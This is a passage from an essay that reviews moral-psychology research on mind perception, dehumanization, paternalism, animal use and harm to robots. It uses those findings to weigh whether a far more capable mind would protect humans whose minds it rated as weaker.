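
Khamitov and colleagues' measure matters more for the hopeful argument, because a superior mind would look down on us for reasoning badly. The argument also requires that people who seem low in agency seem high in feeling. But in Study 5, people who saw more agency in John also tended to think he could feel more (a correlation of 0.62), and the mugger who did it for fun scored lower on both. Khamitov and colleagues mention that a reanalysis of the 2007 mind survey found a correlation of 0.90 between its raw agency and experience ratings, which the published factor analysis could not have shown.

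### Harmfulness without a loss of mind

Harmfulness might also reduce moral standing directly, whatever people think of the creature's mind. Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) tested this in *Cruel nature* with four studies about animals. People gave less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, and the effect did not depend on how intelligent or how able to feel the animals seemed.

The animal's disposition affected its moral standing more than its ability to act on that disposition did. A vicious creature may therefore lose standing even if it is too weak to do damage. The effect came mainly from concern for human welfare, so people objected to animals that threaten humans in particular. Other observers might similarly care most about threats to their own kind.

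If harmfulness lowers moral standing directly, low agency may be only a side effect in Khamitov and colleagues' studies. Their cigarette study gives some support for this. People saw less agency in the maker of ordinary cigarettes than in the maker of less harmful ones, but gave the two firms about the same moral standing. Standing fell only for the maker of more harmful cigarettes, although it seemed to have no less agency than the maker of ordinary ones.

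Harmful people who seem irrational don't necessarily get leniency either. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, asked people in Australia and the United States about violent criminals, child molesters and white-collar criminals. In the study that measured blame, with 120 Americans, the less human an offender seemed, the more participants blamed him. The correlation was modest, at 0.24 after allowing for the type of crime. The researchers had thought the opposite was possible, because a dehumanized offender might seem less able to control himself and therefore less to blame.

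Participants also recommended longer and harsher sentences for offenders who seemed less human to them, and were more doubtful about rehabilitation. The link with sentencing remained after the researchers controlled for moral outrage. They suggest that when people liken an offender to an animal, the offender may seem less sensitive to pain, more dangerous and harder to control, so severe punishment looks necessary. But the researchers measured dehumanization and did not manipulate it, so wanting a long sentence could instead have led people to see the offender as less human.

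Their result is the opposite of the one for Matthew, the man with a severe mental disability whom people blamed less for a killing. Respondents learned about Matthew's disability before they heard about the killing, so they had an explanation for it that didn't depend on the crime. People inferred an ordinary offender's lack of self-restraint from the crime itself, so it made him look worse.

### Attention to the body

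The strongest case for typecasting comes from research on objectification, the tendency to see a person as a mere object. *More Than a Body* (Gray, Knobe and colleagues, 2011) argues that focusing on someone's body only changes the kind of mind people see in them. Critics of sexualized images argue instead that this focus takes attention away from the person's mind altogether.

In their first experiment, 159 people saw a photograph of a student, Erin or Aaron, with a short description of the student's courses, clubs and weekends. Some saw only the student's face, while others also saw the bare upper body. Participants then rated the student's agency and experience relative to the average person on a five-point scale. Those who saw the body gave lower ratings for agency (self-control, planning and acting morally), 2.90 compared with 3.23, and higher ratings for experience, 3.65 compared with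 3.38.

The proposed explanation is that people intuitively contrast a rational mind with a feeling body. The more they think about the body, the more they think about its sensations. Gray and colleagues suggest that agency and experience trade off when people compare two things, such as mind and body or two people in a moral act.

The measure of experience was rather narrow. It covered only pleasure and desire, because the researchers dropped hunger, which had almost no correlation with the other two items. Viewers might well attribute both pleasure and desire to an attractive person photographed with bare shoulders without thinking that the person is especially sensitive to pain.

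In later experiments in the series, when people saw someone as a body, they held that person less morally responsible but thought them more sensitive to harm. Exposed skin also made people more protective when electric shocks were involved. Lower perceived agency therefore went with more perceived feeling and more protection, as the hopeful argument requires. But the students didn't look stupid, dangerous or in any way inferior, so the result doesn't show that a low opinion of someone's intelligence makes people protective.

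In *What drives female objectification?* (Kellie, Blake and Brooks, 2019), 279 people rated full-body photographs of 56 women for attractiveness, age and openness to casual sex, and 1,695 others rated the same women's minds and moral status. Women who looked more open to casual sex got lower ratings for both mental capacity and moral status, while attractive women tended to get higher ratings for both. Kellie and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people thought sexualized women suffered less from sexual assault.

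The photographs varied in much more than bare skin, so the study is not a direct test of Gray and colleagues' experiments. But it suggests that the same outfit can increase or reduce concern for a woman, depending on what the observer infers about her from it.

### Can both sides be right?

These findings can be reconciled if people care more about a being low in agency when it seems harmless and able to feel, but grant it less moral standing when it seems dangerous or irrational. The table gives the results for the students and the muggers as amount of mind and kind of mind, the two quantities from the rotated axes, without the division by √2. The photograph study used a five-point scale and the mugger study a seven-point one, so scores are comparable only between the two versions within each study.

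| | Agency | Experience | Amount (sum) | Kind (experience minus agency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, face only | 3.23 | 3.38 | 6.61 | 0.15 |
| Student, face and body | 2.90 | 3.65 | 6.55 | 0.75 |
| Mugger who needs food | 3.79 | 5.23 | 9.02 | 1.44 |
| Mugger who does it for fun | 3.26 | 4.81 | 8.07 | 1.55 |

When people were shown the student's body, the student seemed to have less agency but more capacity to feel, so the total amount of mind they saw stayed almost the same. Typecasting describes this result well. Dehumanization describes how people saw the person who mugged for fun, who seemed to have less agency and less capacity to feel, with little change in the balance between the two.

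The proposed rule also fits infants, who can't reason but don't frighten anyone, and the animals in *Cruel nature*, which lost standing when they seemed disposed to do harm. But "irrational" isn't quite the right word, because an infant is less rational than any mugger. Failing to reason or use self-control seems to count against people only when the observer thinks they could have done so. An infant can't do better, and the respondents who judged Matthew knew of a diagnosis that could explain why he might not.

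Some results fit this rule less well. The women in Kellie and colleagues' photographs hadn't threatened or hurt anyone. The rule would cover them only if it counted sexual disapproval as a kind of danger, and a rule that flexible is hard to test. The bus hijacker seemed more harmful and less capable than the fraudster, but his moral standing was not detectably lower. Perhaps people make few further distinctions once someone seems bad enough.

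It is also unclear whether being judged low in agency contributes to the loss of moral standing when a person seems dangerous. A simpler explanation would be that people withdraw protection from anyone who seems harmful, clever or stupid, and then think less of that person's mind. If so, our low ability would do little to lower our moral standing with a superior mind, but it wouldn't protect us either if that mind thought us dangerous.

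Separating these explanations would take an experiment that varied ability and harmfulness independently. Participants might read about a man who planned poorly because of a brain injury, or about an equally likeable man without an injury, and learn that he was either gentle or violent. They would then rate how much he felt and how far he deserved protection. If the reconciliation is right, the injury should raise the gentle man's standing and lower the violent man's. If only harmfulness matters, the injury should make little difference to either. Khamitov and colleagues propose a similar design that varies whether an offender can understand the consequences of his actions separately from how much people want to punish him.

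## Are weaker minds protected from pain, from death or from being overruled?

Concern for a being can protect its welfare, its life or its freedom to make its own choices, but not necessarily all three. For example, a kind owner may ask a vet to put down an old dog in constant pain. This protects the dog's welfare by ending its life, and the dog has no say in the decision. Most of the experiments on children, disabled people and students measured how much pain people perceived or how wrong they thought harm was in general, so they provide little evidence about whether people would protect a weaker mind's welfare, life or freedom to choose.

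*Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) notes that people accept euthanasia far more readily for animals than for humans, even though only humans can consent to it. This may be because people mainly want to spare animals pain, while with humans they also want to preserve life.

### Torture or death

Myers and colleagues expected the two dimensions of mind, experience and agency, to matter for different harms. Torture is worse for a victim who can feel more. A painless death takes away a future, and it cuts off more plans when the victim thinks and plans more. If people judge this way, we should expect them to give a being with much experience and little agency strong protection from pain and weaker protection from death. Defenders of the hopeful argument want a superior mind to see humans as that kind of being.

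In Study 1, 149 American and Canadian adults compared two people who do harm for fun. One shoots random victims in the head, killing them instantly and painlessly. The other captures random victims, tortures them briefly and lets them go. Half the participants read about animal victims and half about human victims, and all rated which act was morally worse, from 1 (torture much worse) to 7 (killing much worse). On average, they judged torture worse for animals (3.00) and killing worse for humans (4.53). The difference between the groups was large (d = 0.79), although the human average was only about half a point above the scale's midpoint.

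In Study 2, 161 psychology students at the University of Warwick, nearly nine in ten of them women, judged 22 specific victims. Half were human and half were animals, and they included a CEO, a baby, an octopus and a police dog. The students rated how well each victim could think and how much it could feel, from 1 to 5, and said on a six-point scale whether torturing or killing it was worse.

This time participants leaned towards judging torture worse than killing for both groups, by 1.10 points for animals and 0.54 for humans. Study 1's finding that killing a human is worse did not replicate, but the difference between humans and animals did. Myers and colleagues suggest that it is easier to imagine a bus driver or a child being tortured than an unspecified "person".

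Agency and experience had opposite effects, as expected. Each extra point of agency moved answers 0.21 points towards killing being worse, and each extra point of experience moved them 0.12 points towards torture being worse. Being human moved answers another 0.32 points towards killing, about as much as a point and a half of agency. Among the humans, answers for the baby, the child and the person with a severe mental disability were closest to those for animals, and participants clearly judged torture worse than killing. For the accountant, the CEO, the doctor and the teacher, participants did not reliably judge either one worse.

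Participants only compared torture with killing for the same victim, so their answers don't show that they think a baby's death matters less than a doctor's. They would have given the same answers if they thought all killing equally bad and torturing a baby especially cruel. Myers and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind, based on empathy, and one result supports them. The students rated their own agency among the highest, yet they also thought it clearly worse to torture them than to kill them, presumably because they found the torture easy to imagine and not because they placed little value on their own lives.

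Study 3 separated death from pain. Another 163 Warwick students imagined two criminals, each holding a different victim. For some students, both criminals planned a painless killing, and for the others, both planned torture followed by release. For each of the 21 possible pairs of seven victims, the students said which criminal they would stop, which act was worse, which criminal was more evil and which deserved more punishment. In the table, a positive score means that students condemned harm to that victim more than harm to the others.

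| Victim | Agency | Experience | Torture | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.89 | 4.92 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Orangutan | 4.21 | 4.30 | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Dog | 3.65 | 4.08 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| Octopus | 3.11 | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Cow | 2.80 | 3.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Pigeon | 2.45 | 2.58 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Ant | 2.66 | 2.19 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Experience predicted condemnation of both harms, and agency predicted neither once the analysis included experience. In the clearest example, students judged the ant slightly better at thinking than the pigeon but less able to feel, and they cared much less about what happened to it.

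Once the researchers accounted for how much a victim seemed to feel, knowing whether the victim was human did not help them predict judgments of torture. It helped a great deal in predicting judgments of killing, although being human had only a small effect on those judgments.

These results are more reassuring for humans than the theory behind them. If agency adds nothing to the wrongness of killing, then a low opinion of our thinking would not make our deaths matter less. But agency and experience were correlated at 0.82 in this study, so the analysis could hardly separate their effects. The only human victim was an unspecified person, so the study did not compare killing a baby or a disabled adult with killing a doctor.

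Custom may also explain part of the pattern, since people kill animals for food and sport but have no accepted reason to torture them. Myers and colleagues think their data on farm animals fit this explanation, but the data seem to be evidence against it. If the habit of slaughter made killing look less bad, the preference for death over torture should have been stronger for farm animals, but it was weaker.

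### Lives that people will trade

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed the principle of "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows us to sacrifice a few animals whenever that saves more, but gives humans rights that forbid treating them this way. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2020), Caviola, Kahane and colleagues ran ten studies with 4,662 participants to test whether people think like this.

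In the main dilemma, a rare virus will kill 100 individuals, and the only way to find a vaccine is to infect 10 healthy ones, who will die. Participants rated infecting them from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). In Study 1, with 905 Americans, 65 percent said that it was never right to kill 10 humans, however many other humans it saved. Between 25 and 39 percent said the same about animals, depending on the species. People therefore grant animals some protection from sacrifice, contrary to Nozick's principle, but much less than they grant humans.

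Later studies varied the kind of mind the victim had, and the table shows the results most relevant to weaker minds. The wording and participants changed between studies, so the ratings are best compared within a study.

| Study | Those killed and saved | How right it is to kill 10 to save 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans | 2.85 |
| 1 | Chimpanzees | 4.35 |
| 1 | Pigs | 4.85 |
| 8 | Humans with severe cognitive impairments | 3.47 |
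| 8 | Chimpanzees more intelligent than those humans | 4.43 |
| 9 | Intelligent aliens that can feel | 3.90 |
| 9 | Unintelligent aliens that can feel | 4.33 |
| 9 | Intelligent aliens that cannot feel | 3.95 |
| 9 | Unintelligent aliens that cannot feel | 4.44 |
| 10 | Human patients who will never feel anything again | 3.10 |
| 10 | Puppies with an extreme capacity for pain and joy | 3.80 |

Study 8 shows that a human can have low intelligence without losing much protection. People were more willing to sacrifice chimpanzees than impaired humans, although they accepted that the humans were less intelligent. But the study had no group of humans with ordinary abilities, so it cannot show whether the impairment reduced protection at all. The lower rating for humans in Study 1 hints that it might have.

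The alien study is the cleanest test of intelligence because it compares members of the same invented species. Its 625 participants thought it more acceptable to sacrifice the unintelligent aliens than the intelligent ones. The difference was small, less than half a point, but it goes against the idea that people protect weaker minds. The aliens' capacity to feel made no detectable difference, as in the earlier experiment by Sytsma and Machery. This surprised Caviola and colleagues, who thought their descriptions of feeling might have been too thin. Participants may also have found it hard to care about beings they could barely picture.

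In Study 10, participants were more averse to harming the puppies than to harming the unconscious patients (7.73 against 6.91 out of nine). Yet they thought killing the puppies for the greater good was more acceptable than killing the patients.

Closeness did not explain the gap between humans and animals. In Study 7, participants who imagined that all the dogs were their own, or that all the humans were their brothers, gave much the same answers as those who imagined strangers. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues found in *Becoming speciesist* that children put humans before animals less than adults do, so the preference for humans may partly develop with age.

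A superior mind that saw humans as people see pigs might still care a good deal about how many of us survived. It could refuse to harm us for fun and prefer painless methods, but also run vaccine trials on 10 of us to save 100, and those 10 would have little protection.

### Which child to save

When people choose whom to rescue, they do not simply favour the most helpless. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, describes a dilemma studied by psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and Justin Landy. A doctor has one dose of a drug and three patients dying of flu: an infant, a 10-year-old and a 35-year-old. Most people would save the 10-year-old. Landy told the magazine that priority peaks between ages 9 and 12.

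People who considered only helplessness, or only the years each patient has left, would put the infant first, while those who considered only ability would favour the adult. Goodwin and Landy (2014), in *Valuing different human lives*, asked people to think aloud as they chose between patients. Those who preferred older children to younger ones mentioned that more had been invested in the older children's lives, that they had closer relationships and that they understood death better. When the researchers varied these three things separately, each made a life seem more valuable, and relationships explained most of the preference for older children.

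None of the three is the same as intelligence, but an infant's undeveloped mind limits all of them. The immaturity that makes an infant seem blameless and tender can therefore count against it when a rescuer must choose whom to save. Adult humans would do well on the same measures if a superior mind noticed our friendships, took our fear of death seriously and saw us as more than creatures that feel pain.

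Goodwin and Landy also found that people treat rights not to be killed as more equal than rights to be saved, though not completely equal. Someone who would never kill an infant may still give the last dose of a medicine to an older child instead. If a superior mind made the same distinction, humans could be fairly safe from attack but much less sure of help when it had other uses for its resources.

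### Help that takes over the decision

Concern for a being's welfare protects its freedom even less reliably. In Study 5 by Caviola and colleagues, 557 people placed the moral value of animals about three quarters of the way from objects to humans. On a seven-point agreement scale, they firmly rejected owning a human (1.43) but accepted owning a pig (5.76) almost as readily as owning a chair (6.47).

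Research ethics has a similar split. Myers and colleagues observe that the rules for animal experiments are meant to limit discomfort, while those for human experiments centre on informed consent. A person may agree to put a hand in ice water for an experiment, but researchers don't give mice a choice about taking part.

People also overrule other people, often with good intentions. In an example from Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping*, someone who gives a homeless man half a sandwich might give a friend money for lunch. The sandwich is paternalistic help because the giver decides what the other person needs. *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) reports nine experiments on when people prefer to give paternalistic help.

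One of them separated need from ability. The researchers told 202 Americans about an African people called the Nians. Some participants read figures that stressed the Nians' abilities, such as that 86 percent could read. Others read the same figures in reverse, such as that 14 percent could not. The researchers also varied how desperate for money the Nians seemed. Each participant then divided 25 cents between themselves, GiveDirectly (a charity that gives poor people cash) and the Red Cross (which the researchers presented as giving goods).

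Participants gave more in total when the need seemed greater, 10 cents rather than 7. The Nians' apparent ability had no detectable effect on the total, but it did affect how participants divided the money. The cash charity received about 2 cents more than the other charity when the Nians seemed able, and about 1 cent less when they seemed less able. Participants who doubted the Nians' abilities expected them to spend cash unwisely.

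So a low opinion of the Nians' minds made people less willing to let the Nians decide, but no less generous. The sums were tiny, but a vote with $1,000 at stake gave a similar result. At a Chicago museum, 518 visitors chose which of two charities would receive the money. When a recording described the recipients as ambitious entrepreneurs, 46 percent voted for the charity that gives cash, compared with 38 percent when it described them as starving, illiterate and resigned. The two recordings also suggested different needs, which may explain some of the difference.

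In two other experiments, participants chose rules for themselves, for other adults and for middle-school children. They could choose a restriction, such as a ban on chewing gum, or something milder, such as a request not to chew it, and they picked whichever they thought would work better. One experiment used 288 employees and the other 150 students at the University of Chicago.

| | Oneself | Another adult | A child |
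|---|---|---|---|
| Employees: rated ability, out of 7 | 6.10 | 5.48 | 4.68 |
| Employees: restrictions chosen, out of 6 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 3.89 |
| Students: rated ability, out of 7 | 5.73 | 5.30 | 4.54 |
| Students: restrictions chosen, out of 7 | 3.28 | 3.57 | 5.09 |

Participants chose more restrictions for people who seemed less able. They rated their own minds above those of other adults and thought other adults needed firmer rules than they did. Schroeder and colleagues are cautious about attributing these differences to beliefs about ability. Those beliefs explained part of the difference among the employees, but among the students they clearly explained only the gap between children and other adults. A participant who thinks a gum ban would work could also still think that nobody has the right to impose one.

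Two further experiments suggest how such treatment might persist. People thought restrictive policies against obesity would work better on them just after Thanksgiving dinner than just before it. A recent lapse can therefore make people more open to restrictions on themselves. Observers also saw people who received paternalistic help as less capable than people who received help with fewer conditions, so a being managed by someone else may come to look as though it needs this.

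The usual defence of overruling children but not adults is that children lack the relevant capacities. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, questions this. If we may stop a child from making a harmful choice, she asks, why may we not stop an adult from making an equally harmful one? Most readers will want to keep the adult free, but a superior mind could conclude that adults may be overruled too. It would see adults smoke, fail to save for retirement and start wars, and its claim to be wiser than them might be better founded than any claim of ours to be wiser than our colleagues.

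### The case of infants

Defenders of the hopeful argument can reply, with good evidence, that people would give up almost anything else before infants' lives. *Valuing different human lives* found nearly equal rights not to be killed. *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (2019) reviews research that puts a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. The value for children was between 0.6 and 2.9 times the value for adults, and most estimates were above 1.5. Some studies found a larger gap for younger children, which is in tension with the preference for 10-year-olds in the flu dilemma.

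People will also act to protect infants. Caviola and colleagues told 200 people at Oxford about a planned medical experiment on either 50 infants or 50 young pigs, which would be painful but cause no lasting harm. The participants didn't know the experiment was fictitious. When it was on infants, 38 percent spent time writing arguments for a campaign against it, compared with 19 percent when it was on pigs.

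This reply refutes any claim that low agency by itself makes a life less valuable, but it doesn't show that low agency protects infants. Infants are also human, have most of their lives ahead of them, and usually have parents who would be devastated to lose them. *Who would you save?*, a study of 253 children aged five to ten and their mothers, found that children increasingly favoured younger people as they grew older, plausibly because they came to understand that old people have less time left. That reasoning gives no extra protection to slow-witted adults.

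The evidence therefore suggests that a being people see as a patient is likely to get some relief from suffering, but that its life and its self-government will be less secure. For infants, self-government is the least protected of the three, since adults decide almost everything for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that even older children are not allowed to vote, marry or take paid work in most places.

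Few people think parents wrong their children by overruling them, partly because children grow up and take over the decisions. Humans in the care of a far more capable mind might never catch up with it. If it treated us as parents treat infants, it would need some reason other than our growing up to let us decide for ourselves.

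## Does seeing a being as vulnerable protect it when care is costly?

Few participants in the experiments described so far had to give anything up for the beings they judged. Those who did gave up part of 25 cents or spent some time writing arguments against a medical experiment. Protecting a weaker mind can require a far larger sacrifice, as when a farmer gives ten pigs more room and earns less from them.

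In such cases, someone who sees that an animal can suffer may treat it better or stop using it, but someone who wants to use the animal may come to see it as less able to suffer. Either process would make people who use animals more see less mind in them, so the correlation doesn't show which process caused it. Finding out requires experiments that change either how people use animals or how much mind they see in them, and then measure the other.

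### The pull of the vulnerable

In *A Theory of Vulnerability-Based Morality* (2014), the psychologist Anton Dijker proposes that signs of vulnerability trigger a motive to care, much as a baby's do in its parents. His theory is a better basis than typecasting for the hope that people will protect weaker minds, because it requires only that a creature look easy to hurt, not that low agency make it seem more sensitive.

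In *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?* (2017), Levin, Arluke and Irvine tested the role of vulnerability by having 256 undergraduates read an invented news report about the brutal beating of a child, an adult, a puppy or a grown dog. The students felt less empathy for the adult human than for the other victims. Age affected empathy for human victims but not for dogs, perhaps because a grown dog still depends on people.

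That is encouraging if a superior mind would see humans roughly as people see dogs. But the beating was already over and the students didn't have to do anything about it, so their sympathy doesn't show that they would have taken on the work of caring for the dog.

An infant-like appearance doesn't guarantee protection either. People eat lambs, for example, even though lambs look babyish. In *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, Potocka and Bielecki (2023) mention cuteness among the traits that affect how people treat animals, but also point out that farmers usually have their animals killed as juveniles.

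In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people who watched a video suggesting that robots could have conscious minds were more likely to choose a pro-robot organisation for their donation than people who watched one suggesting that robots couldn't. But choosing who receives a donation is a weaker test than deciding whether to give up something of one's own.

### A farm budget

Potocka and Bielecki came closer to measuring how much people would give up to protect animals. They randomly assigned 471 Polish adults to read a text about colours, a text about the ability of cows and pigs to feel pain, fear and hunger, or a text about the same animals' anger, joy, pleasure and personalities. Participants wrote a short social media post about their text, then rated the minds of horses, cows, goats and sheep.

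They also planned a budget for ten pigs or cows. They expected to earn 23,000 złoty from selling the animals and chose how much to spend on food, housing and vets, keeping the rest as profit. The options that counted ranged from spending 8,000 złoty on the animals, which left the farmer 15,000, to spending 18,000, which left 5,000. The researchers took lower spending as a sign of a stronger intention to commit "instrumental violence", meaning harm to animals for human benefit.

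People who had read about the animals' feelings planned to spend more on them than people who had read about colours. They also rated animals 0.32 points higher on experience and 0.30 points higher on agency, on a scale from 0 to 6. When the researchers analysed both ratings together, only seeing more experience went with better treatment.

This supports the idea that seeing a being as able to feel can make people less willing to use it, but the effect was small. The text people had read and their ratings of experience and agency together accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in budgets. Participants also rated statements such as the claim that raising cattle for food is perfectly acceptable. The texts had no detectable overall effect on these ratings, but they had an indirect effect because they raised perceived experience, and people who perceived more experience accepted less violence.

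Potocka and Bielecki think pain, fear and hunger matter most. The text about joy and personality raised perceived experience more than the text about pain did, but it didn't make the budgets any more generous.

The profits were imaginary, so participants lost no real money by being kind, and even the most generous made 5,000 złoty on paper. Seeing more feeling in the animals led participants to choose better living conditions for them, but every option assumed that the farmer would sell the animals, so nobody could choose to spare them.

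### Meat eaters and the minds of cows

Research on meat eating tests the opposite process, in which wanting to use an animal changes how people see its mind. *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) reports the beef jerky experiment that Gray, Young and Waytz describe. Participants who had eaten beef gave a cow lower moral status than those who had eaten nuts, and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general.

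Gray, Young and Waytz's summary is a little too simple, because eating beef reduced the cow's perceived capacity to suffer only indirectly. People may have first decided that the cow mattered less, and then concluded that it was less able to suffer.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, measured perceived mind more directly. They showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a sheep in grass. The students read that the first animal would move to other paddocks and the second would go to an abattoir, and rated each animal on 15 capacities, including pain, joy, planning and hearing, from 1 (definitely does not possess) to 7 (definitely does possess).

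Other researchers have since repeated the experiment. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, closely followed the original with 959 American meat eaters. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, ran two looser versions in which participants first chose a meat dish to cook within the next week. Some participants saw a picture of the slaughter, and others only read about it.

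| Study | People | Mind of grazing animal | Mind of animal bound for slaughter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study (picture) | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study (picture) | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study (text only) | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 |

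All the drops except the last are larger than chance would easily explain. The published effect sizes differ more than the drops do, at 0.40 for the original, 0.30 for the close replication and about 0.15 for the two picture versions. Much of that gap arises because the first two were calculated by dividing the drop by how much it varied from person to person, and the others by dividing it by how much the ratings themselves varied. On the seven-point scale, people who learned that an animal was going to slaughter rated its mind about a fifth of a point lower.

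Participants in the original study and the close replication always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, but this order seems unlikely to explain why they rated it lower. Tan and colleagues varied the order in their first study and it made no difference. Bastian and colleagues also tested 57 vegetarian students, whose ratings hardly changed, from 5.06 to 5.07.

Their third study made the conflict of interest more immediate. Students rated a cow or a sheep, and about twenty minutes later they joined what they thought was a separate study of consumer behaviour. Everyone wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of the roast meat and a bowl of apples on the table. Half expected to taste the meat afterwards, and half the apples. As the experimenters left to fetch plates and cutlery, they asked each student to rate the other animal, whose meat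 was on the table.

| Students expecting to eat | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| Meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |

This is the best evidence that wanting to use an animal makes people see less mind in it, because both groups had written about the same slaughter but only one expected to eat the meat. The groups' second ratings differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly less negative feeling, as one would expect if seeing less mind in the animal eased their discomfort. However, Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this study, so the most relevant result comes from 120 students at one Australian university.

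The ratings combined feeling with thinking. In another study by Bastian and colleagues, students' ratings of 32 animals' capacities for hunger, pain, memory and planning tended to rise and fall together. Meat eaters therefore seem to see less mind overall in an animal, whereas typecasting would suggest that they see less agency but more experience. If a superior mind viewed us the same way, it would see less feeling in us as well as less thinking, and so would rate us more like a frog than an infant.

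### A kangaroo that other people eat

People may see less feeling in an animal even when they don't want to eat it. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, which none of them had ever visited. Each read one of four versions, in which the kangaroo lived there, died when storms knocked it out of trees, died that way and was then cooked by local people, or was killed by hunters who ate it.

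Participants thought the kangaroo would suffer less if harmed when told that local people ate it. Neither its death nor whether humans killed it made a detectable difference. Calling the animal food was enough to lower its perceived capacity to suffer, with a correlation of about −0.40. The label had a weaker effect on how much participants thought the animal deserved moral treatment, and that effect could be due to chance.

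Bratanova and colleagues suggest that labelling an animal as food draws attention to qualities such as tenderness and flavour and away from its suffering. If that is right, a superior mind might underestimate what we feel just because it thought of us mainly as labour or as occupants of land it wanted to use, even without a guilty conscience.

### Can harm make people see more mind?

Research by Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner seems to contradict all this. In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), they report that people can see more mind in a victim because someone harmed it. In one story, a nurse deliberately unplugs the food supply of a patient in a vegetative state, and in another, a researcher stabs George, a sociable robot, with a scalpel. People who read these stories attributed more mind to the patient and the robot than people who read versions in which the nurse or researcher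 behaved properly. A story about a corpse had the same effect.

The usual explanation is dyadic completion. *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants even credited such victims with more self-control and planning, though being hurt requires neither.

The last experiment had the opposite result. Participants read about Sharon, a fully conscious woman whose boss either physically abused her or behaved normally. Those who read about the abuse thought she was less able to feel pain and had less mind overall. The researchers conclude that harm leads people to see more mind in victims who seem to have little or none, and less in victims who obviously have one. A superior mind that recognised humans as conscious would be in the position of Sharon's readers, so this research is less reassuring for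 us than the robot story suggests.

The robot result has partly held up. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) repeated the George story with 429 people and then, slightly rewritten, with 677. Both times, people thought the robot more capable of feeling pain when the researcher had stabbed it. Whether George could recognize and imitate emotions made no detectable difference to this effect. In two other recent studies, with robotic and humanlike avatars, harm also raised perceived mind, but by much less than in the original study.

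Harm had a mixed effect on how people rated the rest of the robot's mind. It raised ratings of pain, and people who saw more pain also saw more mind in general. But among people who gave the same rating for pain, those who had read about the stabbing saw less mind in the robot. Wieringa and colleagues take this to mean that people humanise and dehumanise a harmed robot at the same time. That interpretation calls for caution because they didn't vary perceived pain separately from harm.

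### When the observer is the one doing the harm

The readers of these stories were onlookers, who lost nothing by siding with George. A person who benefits from the harm has a reason not to complete the moral dyad, because recognizing a victim would mean recognizing themselves as the wrongdoer. Potocka and Bielecki also make this distinction, arguing that people who expect to exploit an animal already see themselves as possible wrongdoers and play down its feelings in advance as an excuse.

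In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 Japanese participants to imagine that a household robot broke down and that either they or a relative repaired it or just moved it to the next room. Participants thought the robot more capable of pleasure after a repair, but only when they imagined doing the repair themselves. They also became more reluctant to throw it away.

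So looking after something may lead people to see more feeling in it, which would be encouraging for anyone in the care of a superior mind. But the study was small, and it looked at help rather than harm. Nobody seems to have published a matching experiment in which people imagine stabbing the robot themselves, for some benefit, and then rate its mind.

*Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023) describes the most relevant experiment in which participants did the harm themselves. They had to punish a robot's mistakes with electric shocks, and bruises appeared on its body. Participants felt less empathy for the robot the more able to act it seemed. That fits typecasting, but the participants were following instructions and had nothing to gain from the shocks, so the experiment didn't test whether people protect a vulnerable being when they would lose something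 by doing so.

Other evidence suggests that people who do harm usually see less mind in their victims, as the students waiting for roast beef did. Bratanova and colleagues also mention research in which people who thought their own group had made others suffer denied the victims complex mental states. I expect a person stabbing George for profit would behave more like the students than like Ward's readers, but I am guessing from similar cases.

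### Which effect is stronger?

Suppose someone uses an animal whenever the gain, G, is greater than the weight they give to its feelings, E. Suppose also that wanting the gain reduces E by some fraction k of G. They will then use the animal when

G > E − kG, which is the same as G > E/(1 + k).

If E is 6 and k is 0, people use the animal for any gain above 6. If k is 0.2, any gain above 5 is enough. Denial therefore lowers the gain needed for people to use the animal, but it changes the outcome only for gains between 5 and 6. Above 6, people will use the animal without denying anything.

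The experiments suggest that k is small on any one occasion, and that people often go on using animals without denying that they have minds. Meat eaters in the large replication gave even the animal bound for slaughter a mind rating of 4.66, above the middle of the scale. Among people who still eat meat, seeing more mind in animals seems to increase guilt more than it reduces their willingness to eat them. Jacobs and colleagues also found that participants who saw more mind in animals felt worse about eating them (a correlation of 0.25) and thought it more wrong (0.24), but were almost as willing to do it (−0.06). The sample left out vegetarians, some of whom may have given up meat because of what they think animals feel.

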